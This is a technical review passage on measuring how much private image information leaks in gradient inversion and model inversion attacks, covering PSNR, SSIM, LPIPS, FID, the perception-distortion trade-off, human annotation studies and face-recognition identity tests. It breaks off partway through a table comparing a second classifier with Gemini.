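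*Understanding SSIM* (2020) documents several other cases where SSIM disagrees with what people see. A completely black image and one with a brightness of 2 out of 255 look the same, but their SSIM is only about 0.62, so invisible errors in dark photographs may lower the score. Swapping the black and white squares of a fine checkerboard may also make no visible difference, but the two versions score −0.996. Reconstructed hair or fabric can score poorly for a similar reason if a generator produces the right texture but puts every strand in the wrong place.

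SSIM can also miss colour errors, because many programs convert images to grey before computing it. In *Understanding SSIM*, pairs of visibly different colours scored about 0.99. A reconstruction could show someone's hair or clothes in the wrong colour and still score almost as high.

SSIM also adds less information to PSNR than it may seem to. According to earlier research reviewed in *Understanding SSIM*, SSIM without its constants follows directly from a local version of the MSE, and the two were very closely related across a range of images. When two images have similar brightness and an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.8, SSIM is roughly a linear function of PSNR. Many reconstructions fall in that range. Improving both scores is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two.

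### Comparing network features: LPIPS

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by passing both through a neural network, usually one trained to classify photographs, and recording the activations at several layers. It rescales the activations, takes the squared differences between the two images at each position, and weights and adds them up. The designers chose the weights to make the score agree with people's judgements of which patches look more alike. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference.

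Networks like this respond to edges, textures and parts of objects, and small movements change many of these responses only slightly. LPIPS therefore tolerates misplaced hair or grass better than PSNR does, but it can also miss some differences between images. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, note that the first few layers often can't be inverted, because some units switch off and others pool neighbouring values, so different images can produce the same features.

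Dabholkar and colleagues ran into this problem when they took the features that a trained 50-layer classifier produced for an ImageNet photograph and searched for an image with matching ones. Three versions of the search, including one with a smoothness penalty, all returned the wrong image. This shows that matching features can fail to recover the original image, but it is not a direct test of LPIPS. The features came from the end of the classifier, while LPIPS also uses earlier layers, which keep more detail.

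LPIPS also depends on how its network was trained. A classifier trained to tell dogs from cars may not preserve the differences between two women of similar age with similar hair. If a generator fills the uncertain parts of a face with well-formed eyes and skin, LPIPS can fall even though the eyes don't match the original person's.

### Comparing sets of images: FID

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images, such as 10,000 private photographs and 10,000 reconstructions. A network turns each image into a list of features. FID is the distance between the two sets' summaries, which consist of the average of each feature and how the features vary together. With only one feature, this distance would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A low FID means the two sets have similar feature statistics.

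The FID calculation never pairs a reconstruction with its own target. Shuffling a perfect set of reconstructions so that every client got another client's photograph would leave the FID at 0. Blau and Michaeli make the same point about realism in general, noting that an algorithm that ignores its input and returns random natural images has perfect perceptual quality but a large error. An attacker with a good generator could therefore get an excellent FID without any gradient.

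FID can also be poor when the leak is serious. Smeared but recognisable faces have very different statistics from photographs. The score is also unreliable for small sets of images, because it depends on estimating how all 2,048 features from the usual network vary together. Many gradient inversion experiments reconstruct far fewer than 2,048 images.

FID measures only realism, while MSE, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure some form of closeness to the target. Improving one kind of score doesn't always improve the other, even with a perfect attacker.

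### Why the most accurate guess looks unnatural

Suppose the gradient fits two photographs equally well, and a certain pixel has brightness 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. An attacker minimizes the expected squared error by guessing 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.3 and so has a squared error of 0.09. An attacker who picks one of the photographs at random is exactly right half the time and wrong by 0.6 the other half, for an average squared error of 0.18.

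If two photographs are equally likely given the gradients, one showing a head turned left and the other a head turned right, an attacker who minimises the expected squared error returns a faint double image of both. An attacker who picks one at random returns a realistic photograph, but has twice the squared error on average.

Blau and Michaeli demonstrated this by adding noise to images made up of 100 handwritten digits. The estimate with the smallest average squared error, which is the average of all possible originals weighted by their probability, was blurry. Returning the single most probable original also produced unnatural results. About one in eleven of their small images was blank, which made a blank far more probable than any particular image of a digit, so the output filled with blanks as the noise increased.

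Attacks that minimise a gradient mismatch plus a penalty for improbable images also approximately search for the most probable original, so they share this bias towards the typical picture.

### The perception-distortion trade-off

Let $X$ be the original image, $Y$ what the attacker observes, and $\hat{X}$ the reconstruction. Blau and Michaeli were thinking of $Y$ as a blurred, shrunken or noisy image, but their proof doesn't depend on this, so $Y$ can also be a gradient. They call the average error $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})]$ the distortion, where $\Delta$ can be any measure of difference from the original. Realism, which they call perceptual quality, depends on the distance $d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$ between the distribution of real images and the distribution of reconstructions. When this distance is 0, nobody can tell reconstructions from real images better than chance.

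Now consider every method $m$ that produces a reconstruction from $Y$ alone. Let $\delta(m)$ be its distortion and $r(m)$ the distance between its reconstructions and real images, so that a smaller $r(m)$ means more realism. The best realism possible when the distortion may not exceed $D$ is then

$$P(D) = \min_{m\,:\,\delta(m)\le D} r(m).$$

Blau and Michaeli's theorem states that $P(D)$ never increases as $D$ increases and is convex. Allowing more error therefore never worsens the best achievable realism, and near either end of the curve, a small gain in accuracy or realism requires a large loss in the other.

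The theorem assumes that $Y$ doesn't determine the image exactly and that the reconstruction depends on the original only through $Y$. For the curve to be convex, $d$ must also be convex in its second argument, as most common distances between distributions are. The theorem sets no condition on $\Delta$, so a better measure of difference can't remove the trade-off. The trade-off applies to LPIPS as well as to PSNR, although Blau and Michaeli found it weaker for measures that capture the content of images.

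For squared error, the curve is not flat when the gradient leaves the image uncertain. The total variance of real images equals the variance of the guesses with the lowest average squared error, plus that error. As long as any error remains, these guesses vary less than real images do, which is why they look washed out. If the gradient determines the image, as with a single photograph and a fully connected first layer, there is no trade-off and the attacker can recover an exact copy.

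The limit applies only to the best possible methods, so an attack that makes poor use of the gradient can improve in both realism and accuracy at once. Fang and colleagues' search inside the generator, for instance, had better PSNR and LPIPS than the code search on images without noise. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, using six measures of distortion. On every measure, no program combined very low distortion with very high realism, and among the best programs, those with lower distortion were less realistic.

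### The price of realism

For squared error, Blau and Michaeli also proved a limit on how much accuracy a perfectly realistic reconstruction has to give up. If $D_{\min}$ is the smallest possible error and $D_{\max}$ is the smallest error among perfectly realistic reconstructions, then

$$D_{\max} \le 2D_{\min}.$$

The proof uses a posterior draw, an image chosen at random, according to probability, from all those that fit the observation. The true image follows the same probabilities. The two therefore vary independently around the best average guess, each with an average squared error of $D_{\min}$, and the squared difference between them averages $2D_{\min}$. So perfect realism requires at most twice the minimum squared error, a loss of about 3 decibels of PSNR. The enlargement programs with the most natural results lost almost exactly this much compared with the most accurate ones.

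A posterior draw is usually not the most accurate realistic guess. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, calculated the whole curve for squared error, measuring realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance. This is, roughly, how far one would have to move the images of one distribution to turn it into the other. If $P^*$ is that distance for the best average guess and $D_{\min}$ is its error, the smallest error at distance $P$ is

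$$D(P) = D_{\min} + (P^*-P)^2 \quad \text{for } P \le P^*.$$

Perfect realism therefore raises the lowest achievable mean squared error by exactly $(P^*)^2$. Freirich and colleagues show that a posterior draw is the most accurate realistic guess if the observation fully determines some components of the image and contains no information about the rest. In most practical cases, other guesses are more accurate and look just as natural.

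They also proved that an attacker can reach any point between the two extremes by taking a weighted average of the most accurate guess and the best realistic one. *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model* (2025) describes how to do this with a single diffusion model by changing how it samples. So an attacker can make a reconstruction from the same gradient sharper or more accurate, which changes its scores.

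Information theory has a related result. Claude Shannon's theory gives the smallest error possible for a message of a limited number of bits. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) shows that also requiring the output to look natural generally raises this error. The exact numbers don't carry over to gradients, because a compression program can choose what to put in the message, while a gradient contains whatever the network and the loss leave in it. But in both cases, an output can be more natural and less accurate without any change in the information used to produce it.

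All these results assume that the reconstruction method uses the right distribution of images, but an attacker's generator was trained on other people's pictures. If the private images differ in kind from those pictures, like the paintings that Fang and colleagues tested with a photograph generator, the generator's output can look natural and still lose more than 3 decibels.

### An example with a single number

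The effect is easiest to see when the private "image" is a single number. Let $x$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the attacker see $y = x + \text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with variance $s$. Here $y$ stands for a gradient that contains some information about the image but doesn't determine it.

Given $y$, the possible values of $x$ follow a normal distribution with mean $y/(1+s)$ and variance $s/(1+s)$. Guessing the mean gives the lowest expected squared error, which equals that variance. A random draw from this posterior distribution has twice that error, $2s/(1+s)$. The most accurate realistic guess is $y/\sqrt{1+s}$, which is the mean scaled up until it varies as much as $x$ does. Its error is $2 - 2/\sqrt{1+s}$.

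An attacker who sees nothing can guess 0, with an error of 1. To give realistic answers, they can instead draw a random number from the same distribution as $x$, with an error of 2.

| Noise variance $s$ | Bits of information about $x$ | Best average guess | Best realistic guess | Posterior draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
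| 10 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.80 | 1.98 |

At $s = 1$, the posterior draw has a squared error of 1.00, the same as always guessing 0 without seeing anything. But the draw still contains information about $x$. Someone who has to decide whether it came from the right person's number or a randomly chosen stranger's, and picks whichever is closer, will be right about 62% of the time. With a guess of 0, they would be right only half the time.

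The best realistic guess has an error of 0.59 at $s = 1$. Its error rises to 1.00 at $s = 3$, the same as guessing 0, although the attacker still has about a fifth of a bit of information. For larger $s$, every realistic guess has a larger error than guessing 0.

As $s$ grows, the information disappears and the error of the posterior draw approaches 2, the same as for a random number. Yet the draws remain perfectly realistic at every noise level, because over many private numbers they have the same mean of 0 and variance of 1 as the real values. A score such as FID, which compares only the two distributions, would be perfect at both $s = 0.1$ and $s = 100$.

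### Reading a gap between the scores

An attacker can't compute anything from the gradient and public images that contains more information about the private image than the gradient does. If two attacks use the same gradient, and one has a better LPIPS or FID but a worse PSNR, their designers may only have chosen different trade-offs between realism and pixel accuracy. This may explain Li and colleagues' results for clipped gradients, where the generator attack had a PSNR 1.5 decibels lower than the pixel search but about half the LPIPS distance. Since realism alone can lower PSNR by up to 3 decibels, these scores don't show which attack used the gradient better.

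In Fang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the code search scored 3.7 decibels below the pixel search. A perfectly realistic reconstruction shouldn't need to lose that much, so the code search probably failed to use some of the information in the gradient. The comparison is rough, because the theorem concerns average squared error and papers usually report average PSNR, but the result fits with the trouble generators have with very varied pictures.

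Either kind of score measures how much the gradient revealed only when it is compared with the score of the same kind of guess made without the gradient. In the one-number example with $s = 1$, the posterior draw has an error of 1.00, half the error of 2 for a random draw. The best average guess also halves the error, from 1 for the constant guess of 0 to 0.5. The two reductions agree at every noise level, and they would for images too, because a posterior draw always has twice the squared error of the best average guess. Comparing the posterior draw with the constant guess instead would make it look useless, because both have an error of 1.00.

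The natural comparison for a realistic reconstruction is with pictures that the same generator makes without the gradient. Fang and colleagues' code search scored 14.9 decibels on faces when the gradient was noisy. If random faces from their generator, in the same position and at the same size, scored 14.8, the attack would have learned almost nothing about the people in the photographs. If they scored 11, the 14.9 would be evidence of a leak.

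## Do people see a leak where the scores do?

A reconstruction usually does harm when somebody recognises who or what is in it, but a score may not reflect this at all. *Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection* (2024) gives an example using a photograph with a legible face and number plate. Adding noise everywhere except on the face and plate lowered the PSNR to 28.0 decibels but left both legible. Adding noise only to the face and plate hid them but gave a PSNR of 41.4 decibels. An evaluator who used PSNR to measure leakage would judge the second picture the worse leak.

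The errors in real reconstructions aren't arranged so neatly, so this example can't show how often the scores are misleading in practice. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2023) is the main study that tests this by showing reconstructions to people.

### How people judged the pictures

They used five datasets: CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), Caltech-101 (photographs of objects), Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart), CelebA (faces) and Stanford Dogs (dog breeds).

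For each dataset, Sun and colleagues attacked 14 classifiers, made by training two network designs in seven ways each. One way was plain training, four altered the training pictures, for example by cropping or flipping them, and two used a defence, either noise in the gradients or pruning. The attack was Geiping and colleagues' pixel search, which uses no image generator. People judged 600 reconstructions per classifier for CIFAR-100, 700 for Caltech-101 and 100 for each of the other datasets, 22,400 pictures in all. Five people judged each picture independently, and the majority answer counted.

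For the three object datasets, the annotators named what the picture showed by choosing from a list of up to 20 classes that included the right one, or answered "none" if they couldn't make anything out. The study counted a reconstruction as a leak if they gave it the same name as the original. Lucky guesses matter little, because if five people each picked at random from 20 classes, a majority would be right only about once in 900 pictures.

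Most people can't name a celebrity or a dog breed from a list, so for faces and dogs the annotators saw the original next to the reconstruction and judged whether both showed the same person or breed. This question is much easier to get right by luck, since five annotators guessing at random would produce a majority for "same" half the time. The researchers therefore mixed in reconstructions that belonged to a different original. The published results don't include the share of these that annotators accepted, which would be a useful baseline.

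Each classifier's human score is the share of its reconstructions that people recognised.

### Comparing two rankings

Sun and colleagues then asked whether PSNR and the other scores put the classifiers in the same order as people did. They measured this mainly with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For every pair of classifiers, it checks whether the two rankings agree about which one leaks more:

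$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

One example in the paper compares three classifiers. People recognised none of the first one's reconstructions, half of the second's and a third of the third's. The average PSNRs were 9.3, 9.2 and 10.2 decibels. The third leaks more than the first by both measures, but the second, whose reconstructions people recognised most often, has the lowest PSNR. The two measures rank one pair of classifiers the same way and two pairs in opposite ways, so tau is −1/3.

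Fourteen classifiers make 91 pairs. On CIFAR-100, PSNR had a tau of 0.47, so it ordered 67 pairs as people did and 24 the other way round. The table shows how strongly each score agreed with people, ignoring the sign, because a low LPIPS and a high PSNR both suggest a leak. The last column is SemSim, a score that Sun and colleagues trained on the human answers.

| Dataset | PSNR | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
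|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

None of the five standard scores closely matched people's judgments, and they didn't closely match each other either. For the four pairs of scores that Sun and colleagues compared on CIFAR-100, the magnitude of tau ranged from 0.22 to 0.80.

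FID's agreement with people varied most between datasets. It was the best standard score on CIFAR-100 but almost useless on faces, where it ordered 50 pairs as people did and 41 the other way. This is not surprising, because FID never compares a reconstruction with its own original. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure with model inversion on faces. One attack returned pictures that were clearly faces and had an FID of about 358. Another returned some pictures with little in them and had a better (lower) FID of 235. PSNR, SSIM and MSE all ranked the first attack higher, as the researchers did by eye.

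### How much the correlations prove

With only 14 classifiers, rankings can appear to agree by chance. Two unrelated rankings of 14 items will have a tau of at least 0.4, positive or negative, about one time in 20. The CIFAR-100 results for SSIM and LPIPS are therefore compatible with no real agreement, and the gap between PSNR and FID may be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 14 classifiers are variants of only two designs.

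The PSNR and MSE columns also show how fragile these numbers are. PSNR is MSE on a decibel scale, so the two always rank reconstructions of the same picture in the same order. Yet on Imagenette their taus are 0.43 and 0.55. The difference can only come from averaging, because averaging decibel values can rank classifiers differently from averaging squared errors.

The reconstructions were also poor. In Sun and colleagues' sample pictures, 14 reconstructions have PSNRs between 8.6 and 10.7 decibels. If a photograph's pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a blank picture of the same average brightness would score 12 decibels. In this range, a difference of half a decibel has little to do with whether anyone can recognize a chair. Wen and colleagues likewise concluded that the standard scores are reliable when attacks differ a lot in quality but often don't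 match human perception when the differences are subtle.

So the study is good evidence against using a small gap in PSNR or SSIM to choose the safer of two classifiers, but not evidence that people would fail to recognise a reconstruction with a PSNR of 40 decibels. It also ranks classifiers by their averages, so a tau of 0.47 doesn't measure how reliable PSNR is for a single picture.

### SemSim, a score trained on human answers

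To train SemSim, Sun and colleagues took an original image $x$, a reconstruction $x^+$ that people had recognised and another, $x^-$, that they had not. A neural network turns each picture into a list of features, and $d$ is the distance between two such lists. Training reduces the triplet loss, so called because it involves three pictures:

$$L = \sum_{i} \max\{\,d(x_i, x_i^+) - d(x_i, x_i^-) + \alpha,\; 0\,\}.$$

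The loss for a triplet is zero once the unrecognised picture is farther from the original than the recognised one by at least the margin $\alpha$, which is set to 1. If the distances are 0.9 for the recognised picture and 1.4 for the other, the gap is 0.5 short of the margin, so the loss is 0.5 and training continues to widen the gap. After training, a reconstruction's SemSim score is its distance from the original, and a low score suggests a leak.

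They tested SemSim on each dataset after training it on the other four. Its tau was between 0.59 and 0.71, higher than every standard score's on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, it ordered 78 of the 91 pairs as people did. It still beat PSNR and FID there after training on only 50 originals with 14 reconstructions each. When they trained it on pictures from Geiping and colleagues' attack and tested it on three other attacks, including Zhu and colleagues' original one, its tau was 0.73 to 0.75. Agreement was lowest for dog breeds, which the researchers attributed to annotators' difficulty telling the breeds apart.

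The paper also concludes that SemSim works for network designs it has not seen, but the experiment hardly tests this. Caltech-101 and CelebA used the same two designs, and so did Imagenette and Stanford Dogs. Leaving one dataset out therefore usually left its designs in the training data.

SemSim reached 0.69 on CelebA, a dataset of faces, after training only on objects and dogs, so it could not have learned what makes two faces the same person. It had probably learned to detect whether a reconstruction is clear enough to make something out. Clarity is a good sign of a leak when the attack searches over pixels, because failed reconstructions are murky. But when the attack uses a generator, the failures are sharp images of the wrong person, which SemSim was not trained to reject.

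### How later researchers used the study

Sun and colleagues published their annotations, but nobody appears to have repeated the study with new annotators. Later papers mostly cite the study as a reason to change scores, sometimes in ways its results don't support.

*Enabling Privacy-Aware AI-Based Ergonomic Analysis* (2025) uses SemSim as its main privacy score for video of factory workers whose appearance a program has obscured. Sun and colleagues had warned that SemSim may perform worse on pictures very different from its training data, such as medical images. Obscured video of workers also differs greatly from reconstructed images of objects, dogs and celebrities, so the high correlations may not carry over.

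*Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (2024), on training that splits a model between several parties, cites the study as a reason to doubt MSE and then adopts FID. On faces, FID's tau was only 0.10, compared with 0.55 for MSE. *PrivHAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for hiding people in video, keeps SSIM and PSNR but adds a test of whether a face detector can still find a face. That test fits the study better, although people can also recognise someone by their clothes or build.

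Many papers still use the standard scores alone. *FedPix* (2026) measures leakage with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, and *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025), which trains a generator to turn gradients into images, uses these three and MSE. *DRAG* (2025), which reconstructs images with a diffusion model, prefers LPIPS and two other scores to MSE and PSNR on the grounds that these match human judgement better. But in Sun and colleagues' study, LPIPS matched human judgement less well than PSNR did on three of the five datasets.

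### Letting a classifier judge

Sun and colleagues also tried replacing annotators with classifiers. They trained two new classifiers on CIFAR-100, ran the reconstructions through them, and counted how often each named the right class. One classifier was right on 82% of ordinary test pictures, and its ranking of the attacked models had a tau of 0.70 with the human ranking. This is about as good as SemSim, and it required no human answers for training. The other was right on 65% of test pictures, and its tau was only 0.50. The method needs an accurate classifier trained on the same categories as the private images.

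Researchers on model inversion have long used a similar test. They train a second classifier on the same private faces as the attacked model, and count a reconstruction as a success if the second classifier assigns it to the right person. But a picture can pass this test without looking like anyone. Wen and colleagues used an early attack to make pictures that resemble random noise, and such a classifier assigned them to the intended classes with more than 90% confidence.

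Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*. The attacker's search may find a real likeness, or it may find patterns that raise the attacked classifier's confidence but mean nothing to people. A second classifier trained on the same data for the same task often responds to the same patterns.

In one experiment, the second classifier was shown generator-made faces that did not depict the person under attack, and it accepted 89% of them as that person. It accepted fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of strangers, so it was not simply bad at recognising faces; the attack had produced faces that fooled it.

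The second classifier accepted 43.7% of the reconstructions that people judged not to show the right person. A multimodal language model, which can compare pictures and answer questions about them, accepted 15.1% of them.

The classifier probably worked better for Sun and colleagues because they used Geiping and colleagues' pixel search, which adjusts an image to match a gradient, not to maximise a classifier's confidence.

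### When naming the class is too easy

For three of the five datasets, "recognisable" meant only that people could name the kind of thing in the picture. This was a reasonable test for a pixel search, because that attack uses no learned information about what a chair looks like. If annotators could see a chair, its outline had to come from the gradient.

An attack that uses a generator such as BigGAN can pass the same test by recovering only the label from the gradient and generating a random dog of the right breed. Annotators and an accurate classifier would both name the breed correctly, so the study's rule would count every picture as a leak.

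The question about faces is closer to what matters for privacy, but the annotators were not in the position of a real attacker. They were presumably strangers to the people in the photographs, whereas a sister or a colleague might recognise someone from a hairstyle or a blurred jacket. An attacker might also have a list of the hospital's patients to choose from. But the annotators could see the original photograph, which an attacker doesn't have. The human scores could therefore be too low or too high.

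Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no answer simplifies something that comes in degrees, and that what counts as private depends on the task. In a system that counts objects, for example, the private information might be the number of objects.

People also disagree about faces. To check their own method, Ho and colleagues showed 300 reconstructions to four people each and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. On the other 85, or 28%, the annotators split two against two. Coin tosses would have produced that split 37.5% of the time. Dropping the split cases makes the data cleaner but removes the partial likenesses that are hardest to classify as leaks or not.

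### People looking at generated faces

No published study appears to have asked people to judge the results of gradient inversion that uses a GAN or a diffusion model. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on face recognisers and from image restoration.

*Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024) describes a model inversion attack and a test of it with 20 people. For each of 50 identities, participants saw five real photographs of the person and two reconstructions, one from the new attack and one from an older attack, and chose the better match. They chose the new attack's reconstruction 74.4% of the time. This shows which attack gets closer, but it doesn't show that anyone would have recognised the person, because participants had to choose one reconstruction even if both were poor likenesses.

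*DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could recognise reconstructed faces. Its attack starts from an embedding, the list of numbers that a face recogniser stores in place of a photograph, and steers a diffusion model towards a face with a matching embedding. Ten participants each saw 20 reconstructions of people from one collection of photographs and tried to pick the right person from three candidates, each shown in two photographs. They were right 80.5% of the time, and 81% of the time with faces from CelebA. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and *DiffMI* deliberately used wrong candidates who looked somewhat like the target.

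Participants also compared reconstructions directly with the target, and 71.5% of their answers were correct. That figure is harder to interpret, because someone who tends to answer "same" will score well unless the test includes enough pairs that show different people.

These results show that a face drawn by a generator can lead strangers to the right person, even when the attack isn't designed to recover the original pixels. They don't show that gradients leak this much, because a face recogniser's embedding is meant to tell people apart and so must contain information about identity. The gradient of a classifier that predicts gender, like the one Li and colleagues attacked, may contain much less.

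Image restoration can also produce plausible but wrong faces. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) tests two ways of restoring damaged images with a diffusion model. In one test, people see both results next to the true image and choose the more faithful one or call it a tie. The paper does not treat FID alone as evidence of faithfulness.

This can happen in gradient inversion too. *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* reports that its diffusion model tends to invent detail in the low-noise steps, where it tries to add fine facial features. The evidence is a facial similarity score computed by a machine during the attack. Nobody asked people whether the invented detail made the face look like someone else.

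## Does the picture show the right person?

Asking people to judge thousands of reconstructions is slow, so most evaluators use a program. An evaluator who holds the private images can have the program compare each reconstruction with a set of candidates and count how often the closest candidate is the right one. The result depends heavily on which candidates are in the set and how the program measures closeness.

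### Finding the original among other images

A reconstruction of one photograph should resemble that photograph more than any other. Yin and colleagues built a score on this idea, Image Identifiability Precision (IIP). For each reconstruction, a program searches the original dataset for the image with the most similar features in a neural network. The reconstruction counts as a success only if this nearest neighbour is the exact image that the client trained on. For $n$ reconstructions $\hat{x}_i$ of private images $x_i$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$,

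$$\text{IIP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{u\in\mathcal{D}}\;\cos\big(\phi(\hat{x}_i),\phi(u)\big) = x_i\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ gives the features the network computes just before its final layer, and the cosine measures how closely two feature vectors point in the same direction. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The researchers applied IIP to their own attack, a pixel search with several priors, on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The score fell gradually as the client averaged its gradient over more images, but was still about 28% for batches of 48. That figure comes from 240 images, so about 67 reconstructions could be traced to the exact original.

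The ImageNet validation set used in the test has 50,000 images, so a random choice would be right 0.002% of the time. A fairer comparison is an attacker who reads the class from the last layer of the gradient and picks one of that class's 50 images at random, which would work 2% of the time. The attack did better than that, so the gradients contained information about the individual images as well as their labels. PSNR would hardly have shown this, because it averaged only 12.9 decibels even for batches of eight, and a blank picture can reach about 12.

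Some images were much easier to identify than others. When the researchers built batches from the image with the largest gradient in each class, IIP nearly doubled at a batch size of 48. An average over random images therefore understates the risk to clients who hold images with large gradients.

The main experiments also assume that the server sees the average and variance of the batch's features inside the network, statistics that some distributed training systems share. When the attacker used the averages stored in the model instead, PSNR for batches of eight fell to 11.2 decibels, so IIP would probably have fallen too.

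Matching a reconstruction to the right image takes little information. Fewer than 16 bits are enough to pick one image out of 50,000, while each photograph consists of 150,528 numbers. A reconstruction might match the right image because it shows a red boat on the left under a grey sky, and still reveal nothing about the people on deck. A reconstruction can also leak information but match the wrong image, for example when the dataset contains two photographs of the same scene and the reconstruction is slightly closer to the other photograph.

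IIP includes the target image among the candidates because it measures whether a reconstruction matches one particular image. An attacker with the same candidates would already have the private image, and would learn only that the client trained on it. Testing whether a reconstruction reveals a person's identity requires different candidates.

### Comparing faces

Tests of facial identity usually rely on a face recogniser, which turns each photograph into an embedding. The developers train it so that two photographs of the same person have similar embeddings, even if the lighting, the pose or the hairstyle has changed. Most tests compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity:

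$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

An evaluator can choose a similarity threshold and count every pair of images above it as the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks by face. The evaluator can also rank a set of candidates by their similarity to the reconstruction and measure how often the right person ranks first, which is the re-identification rate. The two methods can disagree. A reconstruction may pass the threshold for the right person but be more similar to that person's cousin, or it may be most similar to the right person but fall below the threshold for everyone.

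The re-identification rate also depends on the number of candidates. A rate of 20% is twice what random guessing would achieve with ten candidates, but more than 40 times what it would achieve with 211.

### Keeping the target photograph out of the set

If the private photograph itself is among the candidates, a reconstruction can match it for reasons unrelated to the person's identity. It may reproduce the tilt of her head, her expression or the light from a window, all of which can affect the embedding. The evaluator would record a match with the right person, even though the reconstruction might not match any other photograph of her.

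Wang and colleagues developed DiffMI, an attack that rebuilds faces from stored embeddings. They compared each reconstruction with the photograph behind the stolen embedding and with other photographs of the same person. When they attacked FaceNet, a widely used face recogniser, on the LFW photograph collection, 90.3% of the reconstructions matched the original photograph, but only 74.5% of the comparisons with other photographs were matches.

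Both figures are averages over four recognisers, including FaceNet, the one under attack, which accepted almost every reconstruction. Leaving FaceNet out lowers the second figure to 66.5%. FaceNet matched faces drawn at random from the generator to a target's other photographs less than 1% of the time, so the attack clearly recovered something about identity.

*A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) left the target photograph out of the candidates. In collaborative inference, a device runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. The attacker works from activations instead of gradients, but the evaluator can test the pictures in the same way. To save bandwidth, the device sends only the largest 5% of the activations and their positions. The attacker trains a decoder on similar images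 to turn this message back into a picture.

The researchers used photographs of celebrities, 48 by 48 pixels, from the FaceScrub collection. Their candidate set contained one photograph of each of 211 people. Each reconstruction came from a different photograph of one of these people, so it could succeed only by resembling the person. They measured visual similarity with SSIM and identity with FaceNet:

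| What the server receives | SSIM | Embedding similarity | Right person first | Right person in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.840 | 0.623 | 38.4% | 63.5% |
| Largest 5%, with positions | 0.754 | 0.514 | 24.9% | 51.3% |
| Positions only | 0.751 | 0.510 | 24.5% | 49.5% |
| Positions shuffled in blocks | 0.501 | 0.021 | 1.1% | 12.0% |
| Random positions | 0.276 | 0.012 | 0.6% | 2.6% |

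Random guessing would put the right person first 0.47% of the time and in the top five about 2.4% of the time.

Hoefler and colleagues argue that SSIM understates the risk because the positions-only pictures score poorly on it, although FaceNet can identify people from them. Their own figures for faces hardly support this, since these pictures had an SSIM of 0.751, not far below the 0.840 for the full activations. SSIM and FaceNet disagree more clearly on the pictures from shuffled positions, where SSIM overstates the risk. These pictures had an SSIM of 0.501, well above the 0.276 for random positions, which contain nothing about the photograph. But the right person came first only 1.1% of the time, because the decoder had produced something close to a generic face.

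A decoder can also succeed because it trained on other photographs of a person in the candidate set, in which case a faint hint may be enough for it to reproduce her face. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a decoder that hadn't trained on any of the 211 people. The rate for positions only fell from 24.5% to 20.8%, so most of the leak didn't depend on the decoder having trained on the same people.

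Even with all the activations, FaceNet ranked the right person first in only 38.4% of cases. At 48 by 48 pixels, it might fail on many of the original photographs too. Running the originals through the same test would show how much of the shortfall comes from FaceNet and how much from the reconstruction.

### A classifier as the judge of identity

Ho and colleagues compared the standard test in model inversion, a second classifier trained on the same private faces, with a multimodal language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each reconstruction, they showed Gemini the picture next to four real photographs of the target and asked whether they showed the same person, with instructions to allow for age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses. They did this for 27 combinations of attack, defence, classifier and data. The table shows six of them:

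| Attack | Private images | Images behind the generator | Second classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | Photographs of faces | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Photographs of faces | 95.9% | 34.5% |
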